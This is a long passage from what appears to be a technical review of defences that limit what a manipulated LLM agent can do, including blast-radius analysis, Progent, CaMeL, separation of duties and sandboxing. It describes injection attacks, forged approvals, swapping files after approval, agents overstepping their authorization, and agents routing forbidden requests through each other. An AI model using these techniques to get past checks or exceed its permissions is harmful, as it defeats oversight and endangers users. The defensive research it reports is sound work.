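### A forged approval

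The supervisor is ordinary code that passes each task to the researcher, then the validator, then the executor, which acts on a database of 1,000 email records. The researcher and validator both run on the open model Gemma 4.

The test set has 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe. The researchers ran it three times with different random seeds (numbers that set a program's random choices), so each condition had 108 safe trials and 72 unsafe ones. The judgment bypass rate here is the share of the 72 unsafe trials in which the attack got past the validator, and the unsafe action rate is the share in which the executor carried out the action.

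In the more severe of two attacks, the researchers replaced the validator with a routine that forged an approval every time without calling the model. The executor carried out all 72 unsafe actions when it relied on these approvals, but none when its authorization checks were on, even though the validator was equally compromised in both cases.

| Attack | Executor's checks | Judgment bypass rate | Unsafe action rate | Safe tasks blocked |
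|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged approval | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Forged approval | On | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Planted document | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Planted document | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |
| Planted document, with a filter | On | 4.2% | 0% | 7.4% |

The executor required a signed token, a short message that approves one task, works once, and carries a code computed with a secret key. Whatever the validator had concluded, the executor also checked the requested action against a separate policy that lists what the system may do.

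Against an attacker who held the secret key, the signature check alone did no better than no checks, and the policy check alone did as well as both together. The signature check failed because anyone with the key can sign a forged approval that passes it, whether or not the action is allowed. The comparison used only one seed, but a larger sample would probably not have changed the result, since both checks are ordinary code that gives the same answer every time.

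Signatures may still stop an attacker who doesn't have the key, or one who tries to reuse an old approval for a new task. Safin and colleagues did not test either case.

The 100% bypass rate doesn't measure how easily an outsider could mislead the validator, because the researchers had removed the validator's judgment. The 0% unsafe action rate also needs careful interpretation, because in the main test the policy copied the labels that the researchers used to grade the trials. They repeated the test with a handwritten list of permitted actions that didn't use the labels, and again no unsafe action got through. But the same group wrote both the list and the tasks, and the list matched the labels on all 60 tasks.

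The experiment therefore shows that a correct rule outside the model still holds when the model's review has failed completely, but not how often a company would write such a rule. The result also depends on unsafe tasks differing from safe ones in the type of action or the records they touch. False claims at the refund desk involve the same type of action and records as honest ones, so such a policy would let them through.

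### A planted document

The other attack, a planted document containing a fabricated approval, is closer to what an outsider could do. It never caused an unsafe action, even with the executor's checks turned off, because the validator flagged the claim as suspicious and rejected it.

However, the validator also refused about half of the legitimate tasks. It refused 59.3% with the checks off and 49.1% with them on, but the checks can't explain the difference, since they run only after the validator has approved something. The validator's judgment varied between runs, and with three seeds the 95% interval around the second figure is 28.1% to 70.0%. Either rate would be high enough for an attacker who wanted to delay a company's work.

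Safin and colleagues then added a filter between the researcher and the validator. The filter is another call to the same model, with instructions to remove any claim that somebody has already approved the task and to leave the rest of the summary alone. The share of legitimate tasks blocked fell from 49.1% to 7.4%.

The filter also raised the judgment bypass rate from 0% to 4.2%, or 3 of the 72 unsafe trials. According to the researchers, the validator had been rejecting tasks out of general suspicion, and once the filter removed the suspicious claim, it judged them on their merits and made a few mistakes. The executor's policy stopped all three. The filter is useful for letting legitimate tasks proceed, but it was tested on a conspicuous claim that it had been told to look for, and the researchers warn against expecting the same performance against an attacker who adapts.

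### Agents that exceed their authority

Agents also take unauthorised actions when no attacker is involved. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested this in October with 286 tasks, each pairing a user's instruction with specific actions that go beyond it. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but it also posts sensitive code in a reply from the user's account.

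The researchers ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs, for 6,864 runs in total. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of them. The lowest rate for any combination was 10.5%, with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6%, with GLM 5.3. More reasoning made almost no difference to the overall rate.

Most of these runs (4,032, across 168 tasks) contained no malicious text, only ordinary pressures such as a vague instruction or a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut. The other 2,832 runs, across 118 tasks, included malicious text, either as a direct command or as a forged policy or approval. The 19.2% covers both groups, so it is not an attack success rate.

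For a fairer comparison, the researchers built 87 pairs of tasks that differ in the type of pressure. Agents exceeded their authority in 17.6% of runs with malicious text and 23.5% of runs with ordinary pressure. Ordinary pressure can still involve outside influence, because the category includes messages in which someone without authority makes an unauthorised action sound reasonable, much like the requests that misled current models in Lia and Dipta's tests.

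Zhang, Li and colleagues claim too much when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to go too far in one of them. They built the tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent had overstepped, and everyday work presumably presents fewer such situations. They also left access controls off to see what agents would do if nothing stopped them. The figure is comparable to the first row of Safin and colleagues' results, where the executor had no checks, and is weak evidence about systems with narrow permissions.

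Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. Asking may not have caused the difference, because in 214 of the 313 runs where an agent both overstepped and asked the user something, the first question came after the agent had overstepped.

A limit on what an agent can do works the same way whether a fraudster, a vague instruction or the model's own error caused the wrong verdict. An analyst can therefore estimate a system's potential losses by assuming the verdict is wrong and working out what would happen next, without first estimating how likely an attack is.

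### Working out the blast radius

An analyst can work out a system's blast radius in four steps. The order is useful because each step can enlarge the previous step's result.

#### 1. List what the acting identity can reach

The list begins with the account, token or key that the action runs under, and should include every operation it allows, not just the tools named in the model's instructions. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, notes that an agent that can't delete a backup directly may be able to take on an administrator's role, fetch a stored password, or have another service delete it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in agents, describes methods that map these permissions and define the blast radius as every resource the agent can reach by any path.

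The names and official ratings of permissions are a poor substitute for a list of the operations they allow. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) stud
ies the permissions for Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs use an organisation's Microsoft data. Two of them let a program list and create permission grants. Microsoft gives both its highest privilege level, but one reaches 355 endpoints (addresses where a program can request an operation) and the other only 11.

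Sometimes no permission is clearly the smallest. For example, a program that needs to read the description of a project in BigQuery, Google's data service, can use a permission that covers 286 operations and can change data, or a read-only one that covers 565 operations across 27 services. The first carries more risk of sabotage and the second more risk of a leak, so someone has to decide which harm matters more before applying "least privilege". Xu found no single smallest choice for about 30% of the tasks built from Microsoft's tables, but only about 3% of those built from Google's.

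The list then needs testing, because permissions often differ from what their owners believe. Jarmak recommends attempting a forbidden action to check that the system refuses it, then confirming that the permitted action works while similar destructive ones still fail. The results apply only to the settings tested, so the tests need repeating whenever someone changes a role or a tool.

An ordinary attack test can miss excess permissions, since it records only what the model tried to do. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a banking agent that has to update a rent payment. The agent encounters an injected instruction to redirect a different payment to an attacker, using the same tool. If the model ignores the instruction, the test counts this as a success for the defence, even if the defence would have allowed the transfer.

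Their method instead presents the defence with calls that the task doesn't need and records which ones it would allow. Of the five defences they tested, two left almost the same amount of unneeded privilege open, yet agents completed 37 percentage points more of their legitimate tasks with one than with the other. The completion rate was therefore not a sign of how tight a defence's permissions were.

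#### 2. Find what it shares with other jobs

A job can do damage beyond its own permissions if a more powerful job relies on something the first job can change. Cline's triage job, for example, shared a cache with its release job. The analyst should check what next reads anything the job can write to, and which other systems accept each credential.

Jarmak discusses an incident in which an agent used a single credential to delete a production database and then its backup. Because both systems accepted that credential, they count as one system in this analysis, even if the company's diagrams showed them as separate.

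Permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful in combination. An agent that may read confidential documents and may send email outside the company can leak the documents without exceeding either permission. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) therefore argues that a system should judge each request in light of what the agent has already done in the same session.

Muruaga also gives a formal definition of the blast radius that takes past actions into account. The organisation assigns every resource an impact score between 0 and 1 and gives each agent a ceiling. The agent's blast radius is then:

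resources it has permission to use ∩ resources whose score ≤ ceiling − amount already used

The symbol ∩ means that a resource has to be in both groups. If an agent has a ceiling of 1 and has used 0.7, it can't reach a resource with a score of 0.4, even if its permissions cover that resource. Other quantities, including the number of irreversible effects, have separate ceilings. People have to assign the scores, and any errors in them can make the result wrong.

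When an agent hands work to a helper, whatever the agent has already used has to count against the helper's allowance. Otherwise the agent could get a fresh allowance by delegating. The same mistake is easy to make with money. If the refund shop runs four copies of its desk and gives each one a daily limit of $5,000, its real limit is $20,000 a day.

#### 3. Count the actions that can run before someone notices

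Software can do a lot of damage before anyone checks what it is doing. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that a coding agent erased a company's database in 9 seconds, and TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged deletion of more than 400 files a second. Both appear to have been accidents. Nobody could have stepped in at that speed, so the damage was limited only by what the agent's identity could delete.

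For slower systems, the count is the number of actions per hour multiplied by the hours until someone reacts. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that when an agent retries a step or restarts after a crash, the system may carry out one approved action several times. A refund program that pays a customer, crashes before recording the payment and restarts could pay twice. To prevent this, the system has to store a count of each approval's uses where a restart won't erase it.

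How soon someone notices a wrong verdict depends on what the system records. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* that operators should treat successful attacks as a normal condition and keep logs designed to reveal them. Shah and Kathrotia tested how much the type of log matters, using 120 runs with deliberately introduced faults and 120 without. A log of only the agent's tool calls revealed 16.7% of the faults. Records that also showed where each piece of information came from, and which approval each action relied on, revealed 98.3%. The researchers designed both the faults and the fuller records, so 98.3% is probably too high, but the weakness of the simple log is believable. The refund shop's payment log would look normal because it would show correctly formatted refunds on real orders.

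#### 4. Work out what can be undone

Sharma and colleagues group unneeded actions by whether they can be undone and how far they reach, and give each group a weight. A mistake that someone can reverse in a minute therefore falls into a different group from a permanent one.

| Kind of action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reversible, and limited to the user's own data | 1 |
| Reversible, but affects someone else | 3 |
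| Irreversible, and limited to the user's own data | 9 |
| Irreversible, and affects someone else or moves money | 27 |

They then measure the share of the total weight that a defence would allow, so a lower score is better. Suppose a test offers ten unneeded reads of the user's own files, each with a weight of 1, and one unneeded payment with a weight of 27. A defence that blocks all the reads but allows the payment scores 27/37, or 73%. One that allows all the reads but blocks the payment scores 10/37, or 27%, even though it allows ten times as many actions.

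The weights are a matter of judgment, and the lowest one seems too low for confidential material. Reading a file counts as reversible because it changes nothing, but an attack like EchoLeak exposes what the model has read, and that can't be undone.

Many other actions are permanent in practice. Shah and Kathrotia note that agents on live websites can't withdraw a submitted form or a sent message. Restoring an earlier copy of the system may also fail to remove the whole problem. They cite tests on seven model families in which the software running the model kept traces of abandoned work after a rollback. Those traces changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases.

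An action should count as reversible only if the same bad verdict can't also remove the means of undoing it. Jarmak points out that a saved copy may disappear along with the original if the agent's own identity controls the copy.

### The refund desk's losses

Suppose the refund shop has confirmed that its key can only pay refunds and that no other job uses the key. Then someone discovers how to word a complaint so the model approves it, and submits 100 false claims a day, each on a real order of $200. The shop notices after three days.

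100 claims × $200 × 3 days = $60,000

The $200 ceiling worked every time, but it limits only the size of each payment, not the number of payments. If the shop also caps automatic refunds at $5,000 a day, the software stops after 25 payments of $200 and sends the remaining claims to a clerk. The desk can then pay out at most $15,000 automatically in three days. The clerk could still approve some of the other false claims, which would add to the losses.

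Faster detection reduces the loss proportionally. If the shop noticed after one day, it would lose $20,000 without the cap and $5,000 with it. A clerk who rechecked 20 of the first day's 1,000 requests at random would have an 88% chance of picking at least one of the 100 false ones, but would still have to recognise it as false.

The cap would also delay honest customers, because their claims count toward it. If 500 honest claims a day average $40, they come to $20,000, and most of those customers would have to wait for the clerk. Someone could also use up the cap on purpose to annoy the shop's customers. The shop could apply the cap only to claims above $150, where the false ones are, but a fraudster who worked that out would claim $150 each time and take $45,000 in three days.

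Another rule would be to send refunds only to the card that paid for the order. This changes who can profit from a wrong verdict, though it doesn't improve the verdicts themselves. A fraudster who has broken into other customers' accounts could no longer redirect their refunds, because the money would go back to the original buyers.

Suppose 80 of the 100 daily false claims come from such break-ins, and the other 20 from real buyers who want to keep their purchase and get their money back. If the 80 stop because they are no longer profitable, the loss over three days falls to $12,000, even without a cap. The remaining buyers have to spend $200 before they can claim $200, and the shop knows who they are, so it has a better chance of recovering the money. The rule wouldn't deter somebody who only wanted to hurt the shop, since a refund to an innocent customer still costs it $200 unless the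 customer returns the money.

The software has to enforce the rule itself by reading the card from the order record. Otherwise, the rule would fail whenever the verdict was wrong.

A daily cap also limits only how fast the shop loses money. Five false $200 claims a day total $1,000, far below the $5,000 cap, and after 60 days the shop would have lost the same $60,000. The clerk's random checks would take about 30 days to reach a 95% chance of selecting at least one of these claims, and by then the shop would have paid out $30,000.

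## Designs that limit what a verdict can trigger

The refund shop's rule about cards holds even when the model is wrong, because ordinary software enforces it. Researchers have tried to do the same for systems with many more possible actions. Some designs give the model a short list of actions to choose from, and others check every tool call against a set of rules. A more drastic design fixes the agent's plan before any model reads a stranger's text. Another design, based on a practice from accounting, has different components propose, approve and carry out each action.

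Most tests of these designs measure an *attack success rate*, the share of attacked tasks in which the attacker caused the forbidden action. This is the same as the unsafe action rate. The tests also count how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

### A fixed list of actions

Security teams receive more alerts than they can read, and some let a model sort them and recommend responses, which may be commands that run on the company's machines. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, built a system in which the model names one of six actions and its target, such as an internet address to block, and never writes the command itself. The six actions are to block an internet address, stop a program, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user's account, or run a script from a prepared template.

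Ordinary software checks that the action is on the list and that the target has the right format for its type. It then inserts the target into a prewritten command for the machine's operating system. Finally, it checks the finished command for unapproved programs and for characters that could add a second command. An outsider who misleads the model can influence which action it picks and which target it names, but not how the command is written.

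The researchers staged three kinds of break-in, with 54 alerts in all. When the intruder was guessing passwords, the model proposed blocking the right address 36 times. The other two kinds led to five proposals, none quite right. In one, the model picked the right action but took the target from the wrong part of the alert, and the format check would have rejected it. In the other four, it proposed blocking the intruder's address when it should have proposed disabling a stolen account. Blocking the address would probably have done no damage, but it would have left the account open.

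Koutidis and colleagues count both kinds of error as contained. However, they had set the system to wait for human approval, and it carried out none of the 41 proposals, so the test doesn't measure an attack success rate with or without the list. The list also allows worse mistakes than the ones the model made. An intruder who could steer the verdict might get the system to block an important customer's address or disable a security analyst's account. Both actions have well-formed targets, so a format check can't tell them from correct ones.

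The same system has a filter, itself a language model, that screens alerts before the main model reads them. The researchers tested the filter separately on 200 hostile log entries and 1,000 harmless ones. It raised detection of hostile entries from 25.0% to 94.5% and wrongly blocked one harmless entry. The median time per entry rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, because an entry that passes needs three model calls in a row, each far longer than the unfiltered model's single short call. At that speed, the refund desk's 1,000 daily requests would take about four hours to process. That would be acceptable for a shop, but the delay would be too long for a system that approves logins. Putting a small, fast model in front of the filter cut the median to 0.18 seconds, but detection fell to 58.0%.

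The 94.5% figure is weak evidence about manipulated verdicts. The researchers made 150 of the test entries by wrapping harmful requests from public test collections in text that looked like log entries, and the other 50 by disguising some of the same requests. A filter that catches these entries could still miss a plausible false diagnosis of the kind that Pasquini and colleagues planted, which got past three detectors.

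Setting up such a system requires writing a command template for every action on every operating system and a format check for every kind of target. The system can't do anything that isn't on its list of allowed actions. Koutidis and colleagues note that installing a software fix or restoring an earlier configuration would need a longer list or a person's approval.

### Rules for each tool call

Six actions are too few for a general assistant, which may have to search a mailbox and then post to a chat channel. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent keep all its tools but checks each call against rules about the tool's name and arguments. It blocks any call that matches no rule.

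The rules change during the task. Suppose a user asks an agent to do whatever is on the to-do list that Alice emailed. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The tasks on it are to summarise recent mail and post the summary to the user's own chat account, so a language model proposes new rules that allow reading mail and posting to chat. After the agent looks up the user's chat name, the model narrows the posting rule to that name. If one of the emails contains an injected order to forward the inbox to a stranger, the agent can't obey it, because no rule allows sending email.

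The model that proposes rules works from the same hostile email, so an attacker could try to fool it too. Progent therefore sends each proposal to a solver, a conventional program that can work out whether one set of rules allows anything that another set doesn't. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that the current rules allow, and A(P′) the set that the proposed rules would allow. The change takes effect automatically only if:

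A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The agent's permissions can shrink without approval but can't grow. A change to the rules needs no approval if the old rules already allowed every call that the new ones allow. Any other change needs approval, either from a person or through a setting chosen in advance.

With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, 39.9% of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, another test from that period, the rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. Shi and colleagues got these results with a setting that approved every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user, so the guarantee about shrinking permissions contributed nothing to them. The protection came from strict initial rules and from a model that rarely proposed harmful ones.

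Attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero with a simulated careful reviewer, who was assumed to reject any malicious address. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval, so the reviewer would have had little work.

Shi and colleagues also left out of their tests two AgentDojo attacks in which planted text steers the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. They considered these unrealistic because an attacker who controls the information about a hotel could change it directly, and a person would be fooled as well. They may be right, but of AgentDojo's attacks, these are the closest to judgment manipulation. A rule on tool calls couldn't have stopped them, since the user asked the agent to book a hotel.

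Progent is easy to install. Developers can add a few lines of code, or users can route the agent's traffic through a Progent server without changing the agent, although the server doesn't cover tools built into the agent. Getting the rules right is harder. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when they write them by hand. A model can write the rules instead, but it can also leave out a permission that the task will need later.

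### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a design published in 2025, keeps outsiders' text away from the model that decides what to do. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task, such as finding an invoice, extracting the amount and paying the landlord. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and supplies the amount. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source, then checks those labels against a policy before every tool call.

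CaMeL's labels allow finer distinctions than a permission to use a tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes an attacker who uses an agent's permission to send email to send out confidential data in a normal-looking message. CaMeL can refuse to send it because of where the data came from. Hostile text in an invoice can't add a step, because the program was written before the text was read, but it can still affect the amount. Qu and colleagues point out that neither CaMeL nor Progent protects the model's judgment.

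CaMeL is harder to install than Progent because its interpreter replaces the way the agent works, whereas Progent sits between an existing agent and its tools. CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends a purpose-built language instead, because Python's flexibility makes it difficult to prove where information can flow.

On AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks, with a loss in completed tasks that *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls comparatively modest. But AgentDojo suits CaMeL unusually well. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after seeing something new. They built a test of 60 tasks that all require this, covering shopping, software projects and everyday errands. The average task takes about seven steps across three applications. The agent also encounters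 helpful third-party instructions, such as a checkout page that tells customers to log in first, so it can't succeed by ignoring every instruction it reads.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | With Progent | With CaMeL | Attack success, no defence | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 7% | 0% | 37.8% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 25% | 0% | 20.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 13% | 0% | 11.9% | 0% |
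| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 3% | 0% | 11.9% | 0.5% |

CaMeL also let through no attacks, but this means little because the agent finished no tasks. It writes its whole program before seeing the checkout page, so it has no step for logging in. Progent can change its rules, but the model that writes them had trouble choosing among more than 30 tools. The model's errors built up over a long task until the rules blocked almost everything useful. A third system, DRIFT, also plans first but lets a further check approve departures from the plan. With GPT-4o, it still completed 30% of the tasks and let through 0.8% of the attacks.

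Li and colleagues used older models for this comparison because newer ones have probably been trained on the standard attack, but they report that the same defences also performed poorly with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, which removes one natural way of handling a surprise. A test in which every task needs a new plan is also as one-sided as a test in which almost none does. The right comparison depends on the job, since a refund desk that always looks up the order, judges the complaint and then pays or refers it would lose little by fixing those steps in advance, while a personal assistant would lose a great deal.

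Both tests also used fixed attacks, and *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that such tests often overstate protection. Of five defences that had almost completely stopped the fixed attacks, adapted attacks got past all but Progent. It also found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and told the agent to do whatever a document said. Rules and plans are also hardest to write in that case, because the user hasn't said what the agent should be allowed to do.

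### Learning from past runs

Two systems from 2026 also track where information came from, but they learn from examples which actions to allow. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that a company's agent mostly does the same few kinds of job. It records earlier runs, including the source of each argument in each tool call, and uses these records to judge new calls in up to three stages.

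First, a classifier checks the order of the tool calls and the sources of their arguments. It ignores the text of the documents, so their wording can't influence it. If the result is uncertain, the system looks up sensitive values, such as account numbers, in a list from earlier legitimate runs, and allows a value that is on the list and comes from a trusted source. A language model settles the remaining cases by comparing the action with the user's request. For example, a user might ask the system to pay a bill in a file that contains an account number not on the list. The first two stages can't settle this case, but the language model can match the payment to the user's request.

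Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing fake invoice with the attacker's account number could get through all three. Another weakness is that the agent's own model reports where each value came from, and an attacker may have misled that model. The system catches some false reports by checking them against the original text.

In the paper's headline result, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of attacks and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs on tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, but the researchers had fitted the system's rules to the same runs they tested it on. The table shows Agent-Sentry's results on runs not used to fit it, alongside results for the other two defences. One version of Agent-Sentry uses a trained classifier in its first stage, and the other uses rules found by searching combinations of simple checks.

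| Defence | Attacks blocked | Legitimate runs allowed | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry, trained classifier | 91.2% | 69.1% | 4.3 |
| Agent-Sentry, rules | 93.2% | 87.1% | 5.5 |
| Progent | 88.4% | 93.7% | 4.3 |
| CaMeL | 99.3% | 31.0% | 26.6 |

On these figures, Progent allows more legitimate work than Agent-Sentry but blocks fewer attacks, so neither is clearly better. Because the attacks in this set had all succeeded against an undefended agent, a block rate of 93.2% means that attack success fell from 100% to 6.8%. This isn't comparable with the drop from 39.9% to 1.0% under Progent, which was measured over all attempted attacks.

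Progent's 93.7% is far above the 3% to 25% of tasks it completed on AgentDyn, partly because the new set mixes AgentDyn's tasks with AgentDojo's easier ones. Sequeira and colleagues also gave Progent one policy per agent, prepared in advance from the agent's tools and data, and replayed recorded runs that had already succeeded. Li and colleagues ran live agents, so an early refusal could derail the rest of the run. On a larger set of runs that Sequeira and colleagues generated themselves, Progent allowed only 69.2%.

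They attribute that drop to an email address that belongs to a real colleague in some tasks and is the attacker's target in others. A fixed list has to allow the address in both cases or in neither. That criticism of a fixed list is fair, but Progent's own method writes new rules for each task and could allow the address only when the user has asked to write to that person.

Agent-Sentry relies on records of an agent's past runs instead of a handwritten policy. The trained classifier did badly in the table mainly because AgentDojo and AgentDyn supplied only 126 legitimate runs, spread over seven agents. These were too few to train it, so the researchers added a tenth of their own larger set. When they trained and tested it on the larger set alone, which has 3,299 legitimate runs, it allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs and blocked 96.8% of attacks. A company with long records of an agent's work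 could reach that scale, but a newly launched agent has no records. The records would also have to be free of attacks, since an unnoticed attack would be treated as normal behaviour.

*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a defence shouldn't judge an action in isolation, because refusing also has downsides. The system compares the agent's proposed action with an alternative, which may be a refusal or a different way of doing the task. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, but the invoice contains an extra line asking for payment to account C. The invoice may supply the amount, but only the user may choose the recipient, so paying B is better than either paying C or leaving the bill unpaid. The system learns how much weight to give each detail's source by training on examples labelled with their outcomes, so nobody programs this principle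 into it.

In AgentDojo tests with the open model Gemma 4, PROVISO held attack success to 0.28% and completed 87.6% of ordinary tasks. SecAlign, a method that trains the model to ignore injected instructions, completed one more task but let through 3.5% of attacks. The attack success rate was probably fairly low even without PROVISO, since the standard AgentDojo attack rarely worked on Gemma 4 in *The Agent Knew*. Yan and colleagues did not test attacks adapted to their system.

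The set-up needs labelled outcomes for each new setting. In the AgentDojo test, the system ran two complete attempts at every task in a copy of the environment before choosing one. This at least doubles the computation and works only if the environment can be copied.

### Separation of duties

In a well-run accounts department, the person who requests a payment can't also approve it. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, applied this principle in September to an agent that can run commands and change files on a computer. The design has four roles:

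1. The planner, a language model, drafts an action. It can fill in a form with fixed fields, such as the operation and the full path of a file, so that nobody has to interpret a free-form command.
2. The policy gate, ordinary code with 17 rules, allows the action, refuses it or asks a person. If nobody answers, the gate treats that as a refusal.
3. The executor carries out approved actions, after checking the approval again.
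4. The auditor goes through the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved.

Each approval covers one exact action and works only once. When the action involves running a prepared file, the gate computes a digital fingerprint of the file's contents, and the executor recomputes it just before the run. If anyone has altered the file in between, the fingerprints differ and the executor refuses to run it. The executor records each approval it uses, so nobody can reuse it.

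Jing added both features after tests showed they were needed. In an early version, the gate checked only the description of the action, so an attacker could get a harmless file approved, swap it for another and have the executor run the replacement. In a later version, an approval could be used more than once. Jing found four such defects, all by running attacks rather than by reviewing the design. One was a programming error that made the system refuse certain requests for no reason, so it looked safer than it was.

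The tests assume the attacker fully controls the planner, the same worst case an analyst uses to work out a blast radius. The main measure covers 117 disguised attempts to do something forbidden.

| Set-up | Forbidden attempts permitted |
|---|---|
| Planner acts directly | 98.3% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% |
| All four roles | 30.8% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% |

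The *sandbox* is an operating system feature that limits which files the agent's programs can change. It accounts for the last drop, from 30.8% to 7.7%, and Jing acknowledges that this drop isn't due to the architecture. Rules that check commands miss some forbidden ones because the same command can be written in many ways. The sandbox acts when a program tries to change the file, so it doesn't need to recognise the command.

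The 7.7% comes from a model of the sandbox's behaviour. When Jing ran the attempts against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that could be assessed (7.6%) had an effect. The close match is weak support for the model, because none of those five were among the cases it had predicted. Three deleted files inside the agent's own working folder, and a fourth was unclear because of scratch files the agent had made. The fifth was a real escape, which deleted a file on a different drive. Jing had assumed that a sandbox that blocks writing to a location also blocks deleting from it. Comparing runs with the real sandbox on and off gives better evidence of its value. Of 88 attempts run both ways, 45 succeeded only with the sandbox off, and none succeeded only with it on.

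The full system refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%). The gate had approved all six, but the sandbox stopped them because it allowed changes in fewer folders than the gate's rules did. Allowing the same folders in both might let many of those tasks through. The system took 1,635 lines of code to set up, in addition to the 17 rules, and Jing tested it on a single Windows computer.

Telling the model to seek approval before doing anything dangerous would be much less work, but three current models that Jing gave this instruction let through 90% to 100% of a sample of the forbidden attempts. GPT-6 Astra let through all of them. Jing counted every request for approval as granted, as happens when the same agent answers its own question, and scored the architecture the same way. The models would have done better with a real person answering.

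The principle fails if agents in separate roles can persuade each other. Jing quotes a warning from an industry analysis that agents barred from approving their own requests can get around the ban by routing those requests through each other. Deception also worked on the model reviewers that Smith and colleagues tested. A gate made of ordinary code can't be persuaded, which is also why forged approvals did not defeat the executor's policy in Safin and colleagues' test.

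The auditor depends on a complete log. When two processes wrote to Jing's log at once, 9.7% of the records were lost. With eight processes, 31.3% were lost, so an auditor who reviewed every entry could still have missed nearly a third of what had happened. Making the processes take turns stopped the losses but made each write about four and a half times slower.

### Staging, undo, rate limits and narrow credentials

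*Staging* is one of the simpler limits a designer can add to any of these systems. It means preparing an action, or trying it out in a copy, before it takes effect. PROVISO's trial runs and Jing's prepared files are both examples. Jing's files also show that staging gives someone time to tamper with what a reviewer has approved. Rechecking the file's fingerprint just before the run raised the share of such attacks that the system blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. In a separate live test, two of seven tampering methods deleted a decoy file before Jing corrected the check, and none ran afterwards.

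The refund shop could collect approved refunds during the day and release them together in the evening. Each claim might look normal alone, but 100 claims for exactly $200 would stand out in a batch. Honest customers would also wait a few hours longer for their refunds.

A designer can also replace permanent actions with reversible ones. The list that Koutidis and colleagues use includes both quarantining and deleting a file. Quarantine normally stops the file from doing harm while keeping it available, so a company worried about manipulated verdicts could drop deletion from the list and lose little. The refund shop could give store credit instead of cash for a claim it doubts, and cancel any unspent credit if the claim proves false. Some customers would reasonably object to getting credit for a broken kettle.

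Different rate limits stop different attackers. Koutidis and colleagues describe a ceiling on the number of actions in each processing cycle and a waiting period before the same rule can act on the same target again, but they didn't measure the effect of either. The waiting period would stop a manipulated model from repeatedly acting on one machine, but it wouldn't slow an attacker who moves from target to target. At the refund desk, a limit of one refund per order does nothing against someone with 100 orders, but the daily cap still applies.

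Narrow credentials limit what an action can reach even if the attacker gets past the gate. Jing's approvals are credentials of this kind, and making them single-use raised the share of blocked reuse attempts from 77.8% to 100%. The refund desk's software could similarly request a new token for each payment, valid only for one order, one amount and the card used to pay for the order. Someone who stole the token could use it only to send that customer the refund the shop had already approved.

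## What can be guaranteed in principle

A block rate of 93% describes the attacks that somebody tried. A guarantee has to cover every text an attacker could write, so it needs an argument about the design, and a definition of what the design must achieve. Qu and colleagues proposed such a definition in May 2026, in a position paper that compares an agent to a compiler. A compiler is correct if the machine code it produces does what the original program prescribes. An agent, they argue, should likewise take only actions that reflect what its user intended. They divide this into four properties:

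- *Tool integrity*: every tool or add-on does only what its description says.
- *Instruction integrity*: every action traces back to an instruction from the authenticated user. If the user tells the agent to follow a recipe, the steps of the recipe count as well.
- *Data flow integrity*: data goes only where the rules allow. A password that the agent reads while fixing a program can't end up in an email.
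- *Judgment integrity*: untrusted material can't distort the agent's decisions.

The paper argues that these four properties are enough, because an attack that corrupts an agent's reasoning, its construction of an action or the action's execution always breaks one of them. The argument covers only attacks, though, so an agent with all four properties could still misunderstand an honest request.

### The condition for judgment

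Qu and colleagues define judgment integrity with an equation, which must hold for every change δ that is irrelevant to the task:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

In the paper-review example, q is the user's request for a review and d is the submitted paper. J(q, d) is the agent's decision, such as a score of 5 out of 10. The change δ is a sentence claiming that leading experts admire the work, and d ⊕ δ is the paper with that sentence inserted. If the sentence raises the score to 7, the two sides differ and the agent has failed. Since scores vary between runs, a tester would compare how often each score occurs with and without the sentence.

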